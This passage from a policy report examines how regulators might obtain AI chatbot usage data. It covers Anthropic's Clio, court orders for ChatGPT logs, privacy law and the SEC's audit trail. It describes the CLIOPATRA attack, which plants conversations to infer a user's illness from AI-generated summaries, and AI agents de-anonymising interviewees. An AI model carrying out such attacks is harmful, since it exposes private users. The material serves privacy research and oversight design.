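Clio's summaries were least reliable for long conversations with several requests, where the model tended to mention the more harmful requests and leave out others. This bias suits a safety team looking for misuse, but it would make harm look more common than it is in a regulator's statistics.

The absence of private information in the final descriptions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test used the same automated check as Clio's last step. Any kind of leak that the check overlooks would pass both the filter and the test. But Tamkin and colleagues also tested the check separately on 1,237 examples, and it was right 98% of the time.

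The number of descriptions was also small. The paper's cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per group, so 5,000 conversations would produce only 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. Another part of the paper gives the sample as 25,000 conversations, which would lower this limit to about 1%. A run on a million conversations would produce 10,000 descriptions, so a 1% leak rate would mean 100 leaks.

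### Misuse that other detectors missed

Clio can find misuse that is not visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but Clio put them in one large group, which led staff to investigate the accounts. Staff found that the accounts were working together to abuse the service and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexual role play.

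Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its existing misuse classifiers. Claude scored 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, and the team compared the average score in each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Claude's scores are an imperfect standard, though on 200 conversations they had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings.

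However, for safety work Anthropic switches off two of the privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and the results can be traced to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can see these results, and some of them may read flagged conversations. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for users, promises anonymous and general results when the company uses Clio for research or to study overall use.

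A regulator that received only the research version would therefore be less able to find misuse than Anthropic was. The group of keyword accounts was large, so it might well have passed a minimum size, but the regulator would have seen only that many people wanted keywords on one topic. Somebody had to look at the accounts themselves to find out that they were working together.

### Five people and a minimum of 100

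Suppose a million people each have one conversation with a chatbot in a week, and five of them ask how to disable the safety alarms at a water-treatment plant. The company analyses every conversation but reports only groups of at least 100 people.

If the five form their own group, the company drops it. The algorithm might instead put them with 1,995 people who have ordinary questions about industrial equipment. The company would then report a group of 2,000, probably under a name such as "Troubleshoot industrial control systems". If the model that writes the name reads 50 of the 2,000 summaries, as in Clio, each of the five has a 2.5% chance of selection. The chance that the model reads at least one of them is

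1 − (1 − 50/2,000)⁵ ≈ 12%

Even then, the name would probably not change, because Clio's instructions are to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two.

A lower minimum would reveal the five people, but it would also expose others.

| Group | Minimum of 5 | Minimum of 50 | Minimum of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people asking how to disable the alarms | Reported | Hidden | Hidden |
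| 12 patients at one clinic with a rare disease | Reported | Hidden | Hidden |
| 60 accounts running a romance scam | Reported | Reported | Hidden |
| 80 employees discussing a secret merger | Reported | Reported | Hidden |
| 2,000 people troubleshooting industrial equipment | Reported | Reported | Reported |

No minimum would both reveal the five people and hide the patients, because the rule depends only on the number of people. The company could make exceptions for dangerous topics, but it would need a detector for those topics, which would raise false alarms.

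Sampling leaves out even more. If the company analysed one conversation in 1,000, the sample would have only a 0.5% chance of including any of the five. About 100,000 people would have to ask the same thing for 100 of them to appear in the sample.

Minimum category sizes don't fully protect privacy. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a report on 100 conversations that rates users' frustration as "low" in 70% and "medium" in 29%. The report omits the "high" category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

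A stricter approach is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the published results. For any result and any one person, it requires that

probability of the result with the person's data ≤ *e*^ε × probability without it

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy. To meet this requirement, a system can add random noise to its counts, with an average size of 1/ε if each person counts once. At ε = 0.1, the noise averages 10. A count of 2,000 would hardly change, but a count of five could easily come out as 15 or as less than zero.

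Tamkin and colleagues thought such a guarantee would be difficult to apply to Clio because Clio's output is descriptive text. *Urania* (2025) proposes a system for summarising chatbot use that does provide one. It extracts keywords from conversations, then uses differentially private methods for grouping and counting. The guarantee doesn't depend on a model obeying an instruction to leave out names. It would still hide the five people, because it is designed to hide the effect of a few individuals.

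### OpenAI's fixed categories

Clio finds its topics in the data, whereas Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) chose their categories in advance for *How People Use ChatGPT*. The team, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and took one message from each. None of the researchers read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a model then assigned each message to categories such as "work" or "translation", using up to ten earlier messages for context.

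The classifiers were tested on 149 WildChat messages that people had also labelled. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the model and the majority human label was 0.83 for whether a message was for work and 0.56 for its topic, but only 0.14 for whether the user was satisfied. The human labellers also agreed little with one another about satisfaction, with a kappa of 0.20.

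For part of the study, the researchers matched about 130,000 users with public information about their jobs. They never saw individual records. Six of the co-authors had to approve each analysis, and an outside company ran it in a protected system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. If only 99 users were anaesthesiologists, for example, the system would have hidden that group or counted it under a broader heading such as "medical professionals".

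Fixed categories make it easy to follow a trend. For example, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but at the 2.6 billion messages a day of June 2025, that is about 50 million a day. However, fixed categories can't reveal a use that the researchers did not think of, because anything unexpected goes into "other" or the nearest category.

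The sample would also be a poor guide to misuse. Chatterji and colleagues left out business customers, banned accounts, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of model training, weren't logged in, or gave their age as under 18. These were reasonable choices for a study of ordinary use, but a regulator relying on the results would have no data on users OpenAI had already banned or on those who said they were under 18.

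### Outside researchers and a privacy attack

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions and Anthropic ran the analysis. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude work with real consequences, such as legal or financial questions.

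The researchers never saw the conversations, so they could not easily tell when a badly worded question had produced misleading groups. They tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there failed on conversations with Claude, whose users do less casual and creative writing. Anthropic removed all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected this kind of error. Apart from that, it altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study and told the researchers why. It could not block findings just because they were embarrassing.

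Anthropic also warns that Clio's descriptions tend to exaggerate harm. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude finds a fault in every one, and it may call a correct answer "overconfidence" because it contained no hedging. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to questions about topics, not to judgements of Claude's behaviour or users' feelings. Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use the groups to measure how common a harm is.

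Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to spend two weeks trying to identify users from it. They could not identify anyone, although they linked one group to a popular open-source program. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will also hide more small groups of wrongdoers.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a more successful attack on a copy of Clio that the researchers ran themselves. They placed invented medical conversations among real ones from WildChat. Acting as an attacker who knew a few facts about a person, they planted conversations in the data and tried to learn the person's illness from the published descriptions. With Claude models and 1,000 conversations, they named the right illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% by guessing from the known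 facts alone.

The attack was much weaker on larger samples. When the attacker knew more symptoms and answered only when confident, it identified the illness in 26% of cases among 1,000 conversations and in 2%, or two of the 100 invented patients, among 100,000. It gave no wrong answers in either test.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, and planted conversations would have to get through random selection and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design, and that Imperial's audit did not consider this kind of attacker. Their own tests made the attack easier, because the target's conversation was always in the data. But Anthropic's defence relies partly on secrecy, which a regulator might have to give up. If the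 law required a report on the same questions every quarter, attackers would know when to plant conversations.

### What a regulator could learn and check

Anthropic ran Clio to look for new uses after it released a model that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US election. A regulator could learn from summaries like Clio's that people had begun using chatbots for something new, such as preparing their own court cases. It could then track that use with a fixed category, which measures trends more reliably. This would supply some of the usage data that Stein and colleagues want governments to link with reports of harm.

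Individual incidents would not appear in Clio's reports. Ana's agent sent one passport scan to a stranger, and Anthropic's test agent filed 20 visa applications, so both would fall below any likely minimum group size. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. They also keep the number of groups secret because it could reveal how large a coordinated operation can grow before Clio puts it in its own group. A regulator would need that number to interpret an empty report.

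A regulator also could not tell from the summaries whether a company had reported everything. The pilot left out business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through other companies' products. A company could leave out a region or a bad week, and the remaining percentages would still add up to 100. Outsiders can't verify simpler totals either, such as the 11.4 million banned accounts that Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub for the first half of 2026.

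Outsiders can check parts of the process. Anthropic has published the groups that the pilot's researchers received, so anyone can test whether the researchers' conclusions follow from those groups. OpenAI's team released its classifiers' labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, which lets others look for mistakes. Neither release shows whether the company that made it analysed the right conversations.

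An auditor could test that by sending known messages from its own accounts and looking for them in the results. With a minimum of 100 people and a sample of one conversation in 1,000, this would take about 100,000 accounts, and the test would look much like the attack Anthropic wants to prevent. Recomputation could confirm that a company ran the declared analysis on its records if the company saved the random choices that vary between runs.

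It would not show whether the model had understood the conversations. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated monitoring with human checks as one of the field's open questions. Some human checking seems unavoidable here. An auditor could read a small random sample of conversations on the company's premises. Anthropic's own reviewers read such a sample, of 200 conversations, in 2024.

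## ChatGPT conversation logs in court

A federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the publishers suing it. Anthropic's outside researchers, by contrast, never saw the conversations they studied. No regulator is a party to the OpenAI case, but court papers describe in unusual detail what happened when outsiders demanded an AI company's conversation records in bulk.

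The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The publishers say that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT lets people read the articles without paying. The publishers could use the logs to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and OpenAI could cite millions of conversations about unrelated subjects, such as recipes and spreadsheets, to argue "fair use", a US legal doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

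### The order to keep deleted conversations

OpenAI normally keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then erases it within 30 days. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence, refused to order OpenAI to stop erasing deleted conversations. But Wang asked whether the company could set them aside or anonymise them, and got no clear answer. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". That included data that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

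Three days later Wang declined to reconsider, and gave the example of someone who uses ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes all their conversations. The remaining conversations would then make copying look rarer than it was. Suppose, for illustration, that users delete 5% of conversations, and that 0.06% of the deleted ones contain a copied article, compared with 0.006% of those they keep. The share across all conversations would be 0.0087%, and a sample of kept conversations would understate it by almost a third. An overseer looking for misuse would have the same problem, because people who misuse a system have more reason than others to delete their conversations.

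OpenAI (2025) called this speculation. It said the publishers had no evidence that anybody deleted conversations to hide evidence, and that it already held tens of billions of other conversations. By its reading of the publishers' figures, at least 99.994% of the extra data would be irrelevant. OpenAI also argued that the theory didn't apply to businesses that connect their software to its models, since they can't choose which logs to delete. District Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete data because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

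The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users and most business connections. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement as exceptions. OpenAI never stores prompts and answers from businesses with that agreement, so it had none to preserve. A person who deleted a conversation about an illness therefore had less protection than a company with such an agreement.

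Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang said in May that the order was "not forever". In October the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve logs as of 26 September, four and a half months after the order began. Wang approved the terms in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep saving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of website domains that the publishers named, wherever the users are.

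### Twenty million conversations

In May 2024, the publishers had first asked for logs related to their articles. OpenAI compresses old conversations, which leaves only a few details, such as the date, searchable. OpenAI would have had to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of the Times, so the parties agreed on a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The law firm Anderson Kill reports that the sample came from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. It therefore did not include the deleted conversations that Wang had told OpenAI to save.

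In October 2025 the publishers demanded the whole sample, with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) wanted to hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work, which it would find by searching for keywords and matching runs of words. The publishers' expert had estimated that these made up between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI would provide classifier results without the text, such as how often people used ChatGPT for news.

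In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and on 3 December refused to reconsider. The court found them all relevant because any that reproduced articles bore on the publishers' claims and the rest bore on OpenAI's defence. Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the same data to the authors who were suing it.

OpenAI appealed to Stein. It argued that its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers but was not designed to remove medical details, confidential source code or trading strategies. The court had also let the Times withhold its own staff's chatbot logs, and OpenAI asked why people outside the lawsuit deserved less privacy. OpenAI also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped calls because the judge had not limited it to relevant calls.

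On 5 January 2026 Stein rejected the appeal. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026), Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls were secretly recorded, because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. Stein also found sufficient safeguards in the sample's small size compared with the billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could see the data. According to National Law Review, Stein found no rule requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome method.

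OpenAI's plan would have exposed far fewer people, but the publishers could not have checked its classifiers without reading some ordinary conversations. A random sample of about 9,600 would have been enough for that, rather than 20 million, because it can estimate the share of any particular use to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Finding very rare cases of copying takes millions of conversations, but software can search those without showing anyone the rest.

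### More logs, and a fight over missing ones

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the logs predate a filter the company introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. In *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) describe these anonymised conversations as "recently discovered".

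The publishers asked for sanctions in July, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and of misrepresenting its ability to search its data. *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of uninvolved people. One possible sanction would bar the company from relying on the 20 million conversations in its defence. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed this in August and denied breaking the preservation order.

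The publishers also complain that billions of privacy redactions hid the names of news outlets and reporters, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. If so, software meant to protect users removed the words the publishers needed to search for. A regulator investigating fraud could have similar trouble if redaction hid the names of banks that scammers impersonated.

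Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that by early November the publishers were still waiting for Stein to decide whether either side should win without a trial. In *NYT Says Microsoft and OpenAI Knew Content Use Constituted Theft*, Axadle expects no ruling before 2027. Stein's decision on the sample came 20 months after the first request for the logs. That gave OpenAI time to argue for its users' privacy, but an overseer could not respond to an emergency through such a slow process.

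### Identifying people without their names

In its appeal, OpenAI cited a well-known failure of this kind of anonymisation. In 2006, AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. AOL had given each user a number, which kept all of that person's searches together. The publishers in the OpenAI case selected individual conversations instead of selecting users, which leaves less information for identifying anyone. A live feed that attached the same account number to all of a user's conversations would have the same problem as AOL's data.

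Removing a user's name from a conversation log may achieve little, because a few ordinary details can be enough to identify the person. For example, a user in a town of 50,000 might mention being a nurse and having twins. If one resident in 100 is a nurse and one in 60 has twins, about eight people fit both descriptions. If the user also mentions a condition that affects one person in 20, fewer than one resident on average fits all three, so anyone who does is probably the user. This calculation assumes that the details are unrelated.

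AI models have made this sort of detective work easier. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether language models could infer attributes such as location, occupation and income from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined whether models could identify the people themselves, using interviews that an Anthropic chatbot had conducted with scientists. Anthropic had published the interviews with identifying details removed. AI models with web search matched six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, which in some cases revealed who the scientist was.

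Scientists are easier to identify than most people because they publish their work. The OpenAI logs are also not public, and an expert who tried to identify users could face penalties from the court. But neither fact protects conversations that are sensitive no matter who wrote them, such as those containing a company's unpublished source code.

### What European law would say about a feed

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about people who can be identified by means someone is reasonably likely to use. It usually still applies after names are replaced with numbers. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted that such data may be anonymous to a recipient who has no realistic way to identify people. A regulator that could order the company to name an account holder would struggle to argue that the data is anonymous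 to it.

A company needs a legal basis to send personal data to a regulator. Consent would work badly because the users with the most to hide would refuse. The natural basis is a legal obligation, but under Article 6 it has to come from EU or national law, serve a public interest and be proportionate. A regulator therefore could not make a feed compulsory just by asking for one. An American court order does not create such an obligation either, which may help explain why the October agreement released OpenAI from keeping Europeans' data. Article 9 also requires a special justification for processing data on health, religion, politics or sex life, all of which people discuss with chatbots.

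Even with a legal basis, the regulator would have to respect two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR. Under purpose limitation, it could collect data only for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. If it built a feed to detect requests for biological weapons, it could not simply search the same conversations for tax evasion. Data minimisation means collecting only what the purpose requires, so a regulator that could do its job with hourly counts could not also collect the conversation text. The AI Act's confidentiality rules add a similar limit.

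The Court of Justice has repeatedly ruled against the mass collection of communications data. These cases concerned records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of calls or messages.

- In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies store such records on practically everyone for between six months and two years. The law required no link between the people affected and any serious crime.
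- In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled that member states could not impose general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime.
- In *Privacy International* (2020), it rejected a British system under which telecoms companies sent bulk data to the intelligence agencies, even though the purpose was national security.
- In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day, it allowed general retention for a limited time if a country faced a serious and genuine threat to national security. It allowed real-time collection only for people with a suspected link to terrorism, and normally only after a court or independent body had approved it.

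*Privacy International* is the closest precedent for a live feed, because the companies sent everything and the authorities searched it afterwards. The court based its reasoning partly on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which would also apply to an EU law on chatbots. Supporters of an AI feed could argue that the directive on electronic communications, which these rulings interpret, might not cover chatbots because a person typing to one is not communicating with another person, but the Charter would still apply. A feed of every conversation would probably be harder to defend than the transfer of telecoms records, because it would include the content.

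### The Fourth Amendment and records held by companies

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures" and sets conditions for warrants. It restricts the government, so it played little part in a dispute between private companies, but it would matter a great deal if a federal agency wanted the same logs.

For decades, the government's best argument was the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give that information to a company. Stein's remark about ChatGPT users follows similar logic. So an agency could once have argued that anyone who types into a chatbot gives up protection against the government too.

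The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained months of a suspect's location records from phone companies, and the court held that this was a search that generally required a warrant. Such records reveal a great deal about a person's life, and phones create them automatically. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the court extended this protection to just two hours of location data held by Google (ZwillGen, *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with companies "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

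*Chatrie* came almost six months after Stein's ruling and concerned location data, not conversations, but it makes the "voluntary disclosure" argument much weaker when applied to a government feed. Chatbot use is becoming ordinary, and a conversation can reveal more than a record of someone's location. A federal appeals court had already held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government needs a warrant to read emails stored by an internet provider. No comparable decision has settled whether chatbot conversations get the same protection, and judges don't always treat them as confidential. In February 2026 a New York judge ruled that documents a defendant had made with a commercial AI tool and sent to his lawyer were not privileged, according to Debevoise's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026).

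Companies have Fourth Amendment rights of their own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. The court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining. AI companies would have a strong argument that theirs is not yet one of them.

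Two lower courts have considered requirements closer to a data feed and reached opposite results. New York City passed a law in 2018 that required home-rental sites to send it data on their hosts every month, and a federal judge blocked the law in *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019) because it probably violated the companies' rights. Los Angeles required scooter-rental companies to send it the live location of every scooter, without riders' names. In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), an appeals court ruled that this was not a search of the riders because they had knowingly shared their location with the rental company, though that reasoning may not hold after *Chatrie*.

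The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is a separate obstacle. It generally forbids companies that provide communication or data-storage services to the public from giving the government the contents of customers' communications, or records about a customer, without legal process. In practice, the government needs a warrant for contents, a court order based on specific facts for many other records, and only a subpoena for basic account details. A company may also volunteer information in an emergency that endangers life. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot company counts as one of these services, and OpenAI did not rely on the act in either of its objections. Congress could amend the act to permit a feed, but the feed would still have to comply with the Fourth Amendment.

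### A court order, an inspection and a feed

These rules treat access differently depending on who decides what the company must hand over and whether anyone can object beforehand.

| | Order in one case | Inspection of a regulated firm | Continuous feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | A judge, after hearing both sides | Officials, within limits set by law | Lawmakers or a regulator, in advance |
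| Whose records | Those relevant to the case, though that can mean millions of people | Those relevant to the firm's compliance | Potentially every user's |
| Main European objections | The court must weigh privacy and relevance; a foreign order may lack a legal basis | Officials may take only what the inspection needs | General collection without suspicion; reuse for other purposes; legal basis |
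| Main American objections | Relevance and proportionality; the Stored Communications Act for contents | The firm's right to object first; the users' rights if officials read conversations | All of these, plus the lack of a warrant or individual suspicion |

The EU and US differ less on the first column than the OpenAI case might suggest. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR applies when a national court orders a party to produce evidence, and that the judge must weigh the interests of the people whose data is in the records. A European judge could also have ordered OpenAI to produce conversations, but would have had to explicitly consider whether less data would be enough.

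An automatic feed of conversations to a regulator raises the most objections because nobody considers each case individually. OpenAI could at least object before a judge, though it lost. With a feed, users might never learn that the regulator had received their conversations, and the company might have little reason to object on their behalf if the law protected it from liability.

### Sending signals instead of conversations

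Most of these objections weaken if companies send only narrow signals, such as the number of outages, the model version in use or the hourly total of classifier alarms. A total across many users is normally not personal data, so the GDPR would not apply to the total itself. It also does not reveal any user's "papers" or count as a record about a particular customer. Companies could still object to disclosing trade secrets or to an excessive burden, but those objections are much easier to answer.

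OpenAI made a version of this argument when it offered classifier results in place of text. Wang had accepted it for the logs of OpenAI's business customers, telling the parties in May 2025 to study those logs using classifiers and other "non-content information."

Excluding content does not reliably protect privacy, though. The telecoms records in the European cases and the location data in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* contained no content. If a company sent a regulator the label "asked about suicide" with an account number, it would disclose sensitive health information without sharing any of the conversation. It matters more whether a signal describes one person or a large group. Even group totals need a minimum group size, as Anthropic's experience with Clio's safeguards showed.

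Companies disagree about how much data they need to keep to produce good signals. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a safety system for eligible business customers that does not retain their data. Anthropic plans to require 30 days of retention for its most capable models because it considers the logs essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic expects the change to be unpopular with customers. A court could also order Anthropic to keep the logs for longer than 30 days, so those customers would lose the protection that kept OpenAI's zero-retention customers out of Wang's order.

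## The Consolidated Audit Trail: a central record of US share trading

The United States already has a central database of confidential records from the whole share-trading industry. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) holds the history of orders to buy and sell US shares and options, including the many that never lead to a trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of these markets, required its creation in 2012 under Rule 613, and it took 12 years to complete. Exchanges and brokers now report to it every trading day, but it is not a live feed.

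### Five months to reconstruct one afternoon

On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and soon recovered. More than 300 shares and exchange-traded funds dropped by over 60%, and some shares sold for a penny moments after trading at $30 or more. To find out why buyers had vanished, regulators needed the order books, which list unfilled offers to buy and sell. The same share trades in many places, so no single order book showed the whole market.

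The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the document that adopted Rule 613, describes the investigation. Staff tried to merge the existing records but couldn't remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in sequence. They then combined order books from four exchanges, which held more than 5.3 billion records. Their reconstruction of the day took nearly five months and covered only an estimated 90% of trading and orders.

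The older systems had other purposes. Brokers filled in "electronic blue sheets" at a regulator's request, but these listed only completed trades, with the date but not the time. FINRA, the brokers' regulator, ran a fuller system, but it left out activity on the exchanges. FINRA typically began comparing different firms' records five business days after receiving them.

Most of these records also identified the broker but not the customer, which made surveillance less accurate. For example, one customer of a broker might buy a share while another places and cancels large orders to sell it. In records that show only the broker, this looks like one trader pushing the price down to buy cheaply. Conversely, a manipulator who used three brokers could look like three unrelated traders. The SEC expected customer identifiers to reduce both false alarms and missed manipulation.

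### How one order becomes one history

Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 500 shares, and the broker sends 300 to one exchange and 200 to another.

1. The broker records the order when it arrives, with a code for the customer and the time to the millisecond or finer.
2. The broker reports when and where it sent each of the two smaller orders.
3. Each exchange reports when it received its part and from which broker.
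4. If the customer changes or cancels the order, the broker reports the change, its time and who asked for it.
5. Each exchange reports any trade that results.
6. The database joins these reports into one history and gives it a single code.

The SEC first wanted each order to keep one identifier from start to finish, much like the trace identifier that OpenTelemetry passes between programs. Firms objected that brokers often split and combine orders, and that an identifier visible to everyone might reveal where an order came from. Some suggested the method FINRA already used, in which the sender gives the receiver a routing code and both report it. Each code links two firms' records, so no firm needs an identifier for the whole chain. The final rule allowed this method, which the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls a "daisy chain".

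Because both firms report each transfer, the database can reveal missing records. If a broker reports sending an order that the exchange never reports receiving, one of them has made a mistake or left something out. FINRA's old system could find such mismatches too, but neither firm had to correct them.

The sequence of events is only as reliable as the firms' clocks. If one exchange's clock runs five milliseconds fast, an order that arrives there just before an order at another exchange may appear to have arrived after it. In 2012, some exchanges were already completing trades in less than a millisecond. The SEC accepted that clock errors would make it harder to sequence events across firms, but thought that precise times would still show the sequence within each firm.

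A subsidiary of FINRA runs the database. Authorised staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges, which regulate their own members, can search it for regulatory purposes.

### From real time to 8 a.m. the next day

In 2010 the SEC proposed that firms report "immediately and with no built in delay". It estimated that creating the system would cost about $4 billion, largely because it assumed that live reporting in a standard format would require building systems from scratch. Many of the 64 comment letters on the proposal criticized the real-time requirement.

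Some firms said that live reporting would require expensive upgrades and could slow down customers' orders. Others worried about errors. FINRA was already running more than 40 billion checks a day on the data it received after the event, and was sending back almost 425,000 reports a day for correction. Live data would reach regulators before anyone had corrected it. Most of those who discussed whether live data would be useful doubted that regulators would need it, since an investigation may require testimony from the people involved and several days of records.

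A few commenters disagreed. One said its current systems could support real-time reporting, and another thought live data would help regulators trace events that spread between markets. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, suggested a compromise in which firms would send part of the data after 10 to 15 minutes.

The final rule gave firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report. Firms may report earlier, but the system's operators can't require them to. The SEC concluded that most of the benefits did not depend on live data, and that identifying customers and linking orders was a more useful focus. FINRA's members were already meeting an 8 a.m. deadline, so the industry could adapt existing systems. The SEC conceded that regulators would lose some benefits, such as live surveillance across markets.

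Markets Media's *SEC Retreats on Real Time Monitoring* attributed the change to "intense industry lobbying". The commissioners approved the rule three to two, and the dissenters objected to the changes from the original proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Adopts Rule for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012).

Lobbying probably mattered, but the crash supports the SEC's reasoning. Even with a live feed, officials would have had about five minutes to understand the fall and intervene. Within weeks, the SEC and the exchanges instead began testing automatic "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. Next-day data was still quick enough for some urgent work. In 2012, a manipulator usually had to wait three days for trades to settle before moving the profits abroad, so the SEC had some time to seek a freeze on the account.

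### Twelve years and ten times the records

The exchanges and FINRA had to write a detailed plan for the system, which the SEC approved in November 2016. The 2012 rule required even small brokers to start reporting within three years of that approval. FINRA switched off its old system in September 2021. The operators declared the CAT complete on 15 July 2024, just over 12 years after the commissioners voted on the rule.

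The costs also grew. *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brasher, 2025), a court opinion on the system's funding, compares the SEC's estimates of construction costs with the amount spent. The other figures in the table come from the SEC, except the daily number of records for 2024, which was calculated assuming 252 trading days.

| | Estimate in 2016 | Outcome |
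|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $37.5 million to $65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022, with the system still incomplete |
| Yearly running cost | About $56 million | $248 million in the first budget for 2025; $156 million in the budget for 2026 |
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Records a trading day | 58 billion | About 611 billion in 2024 |

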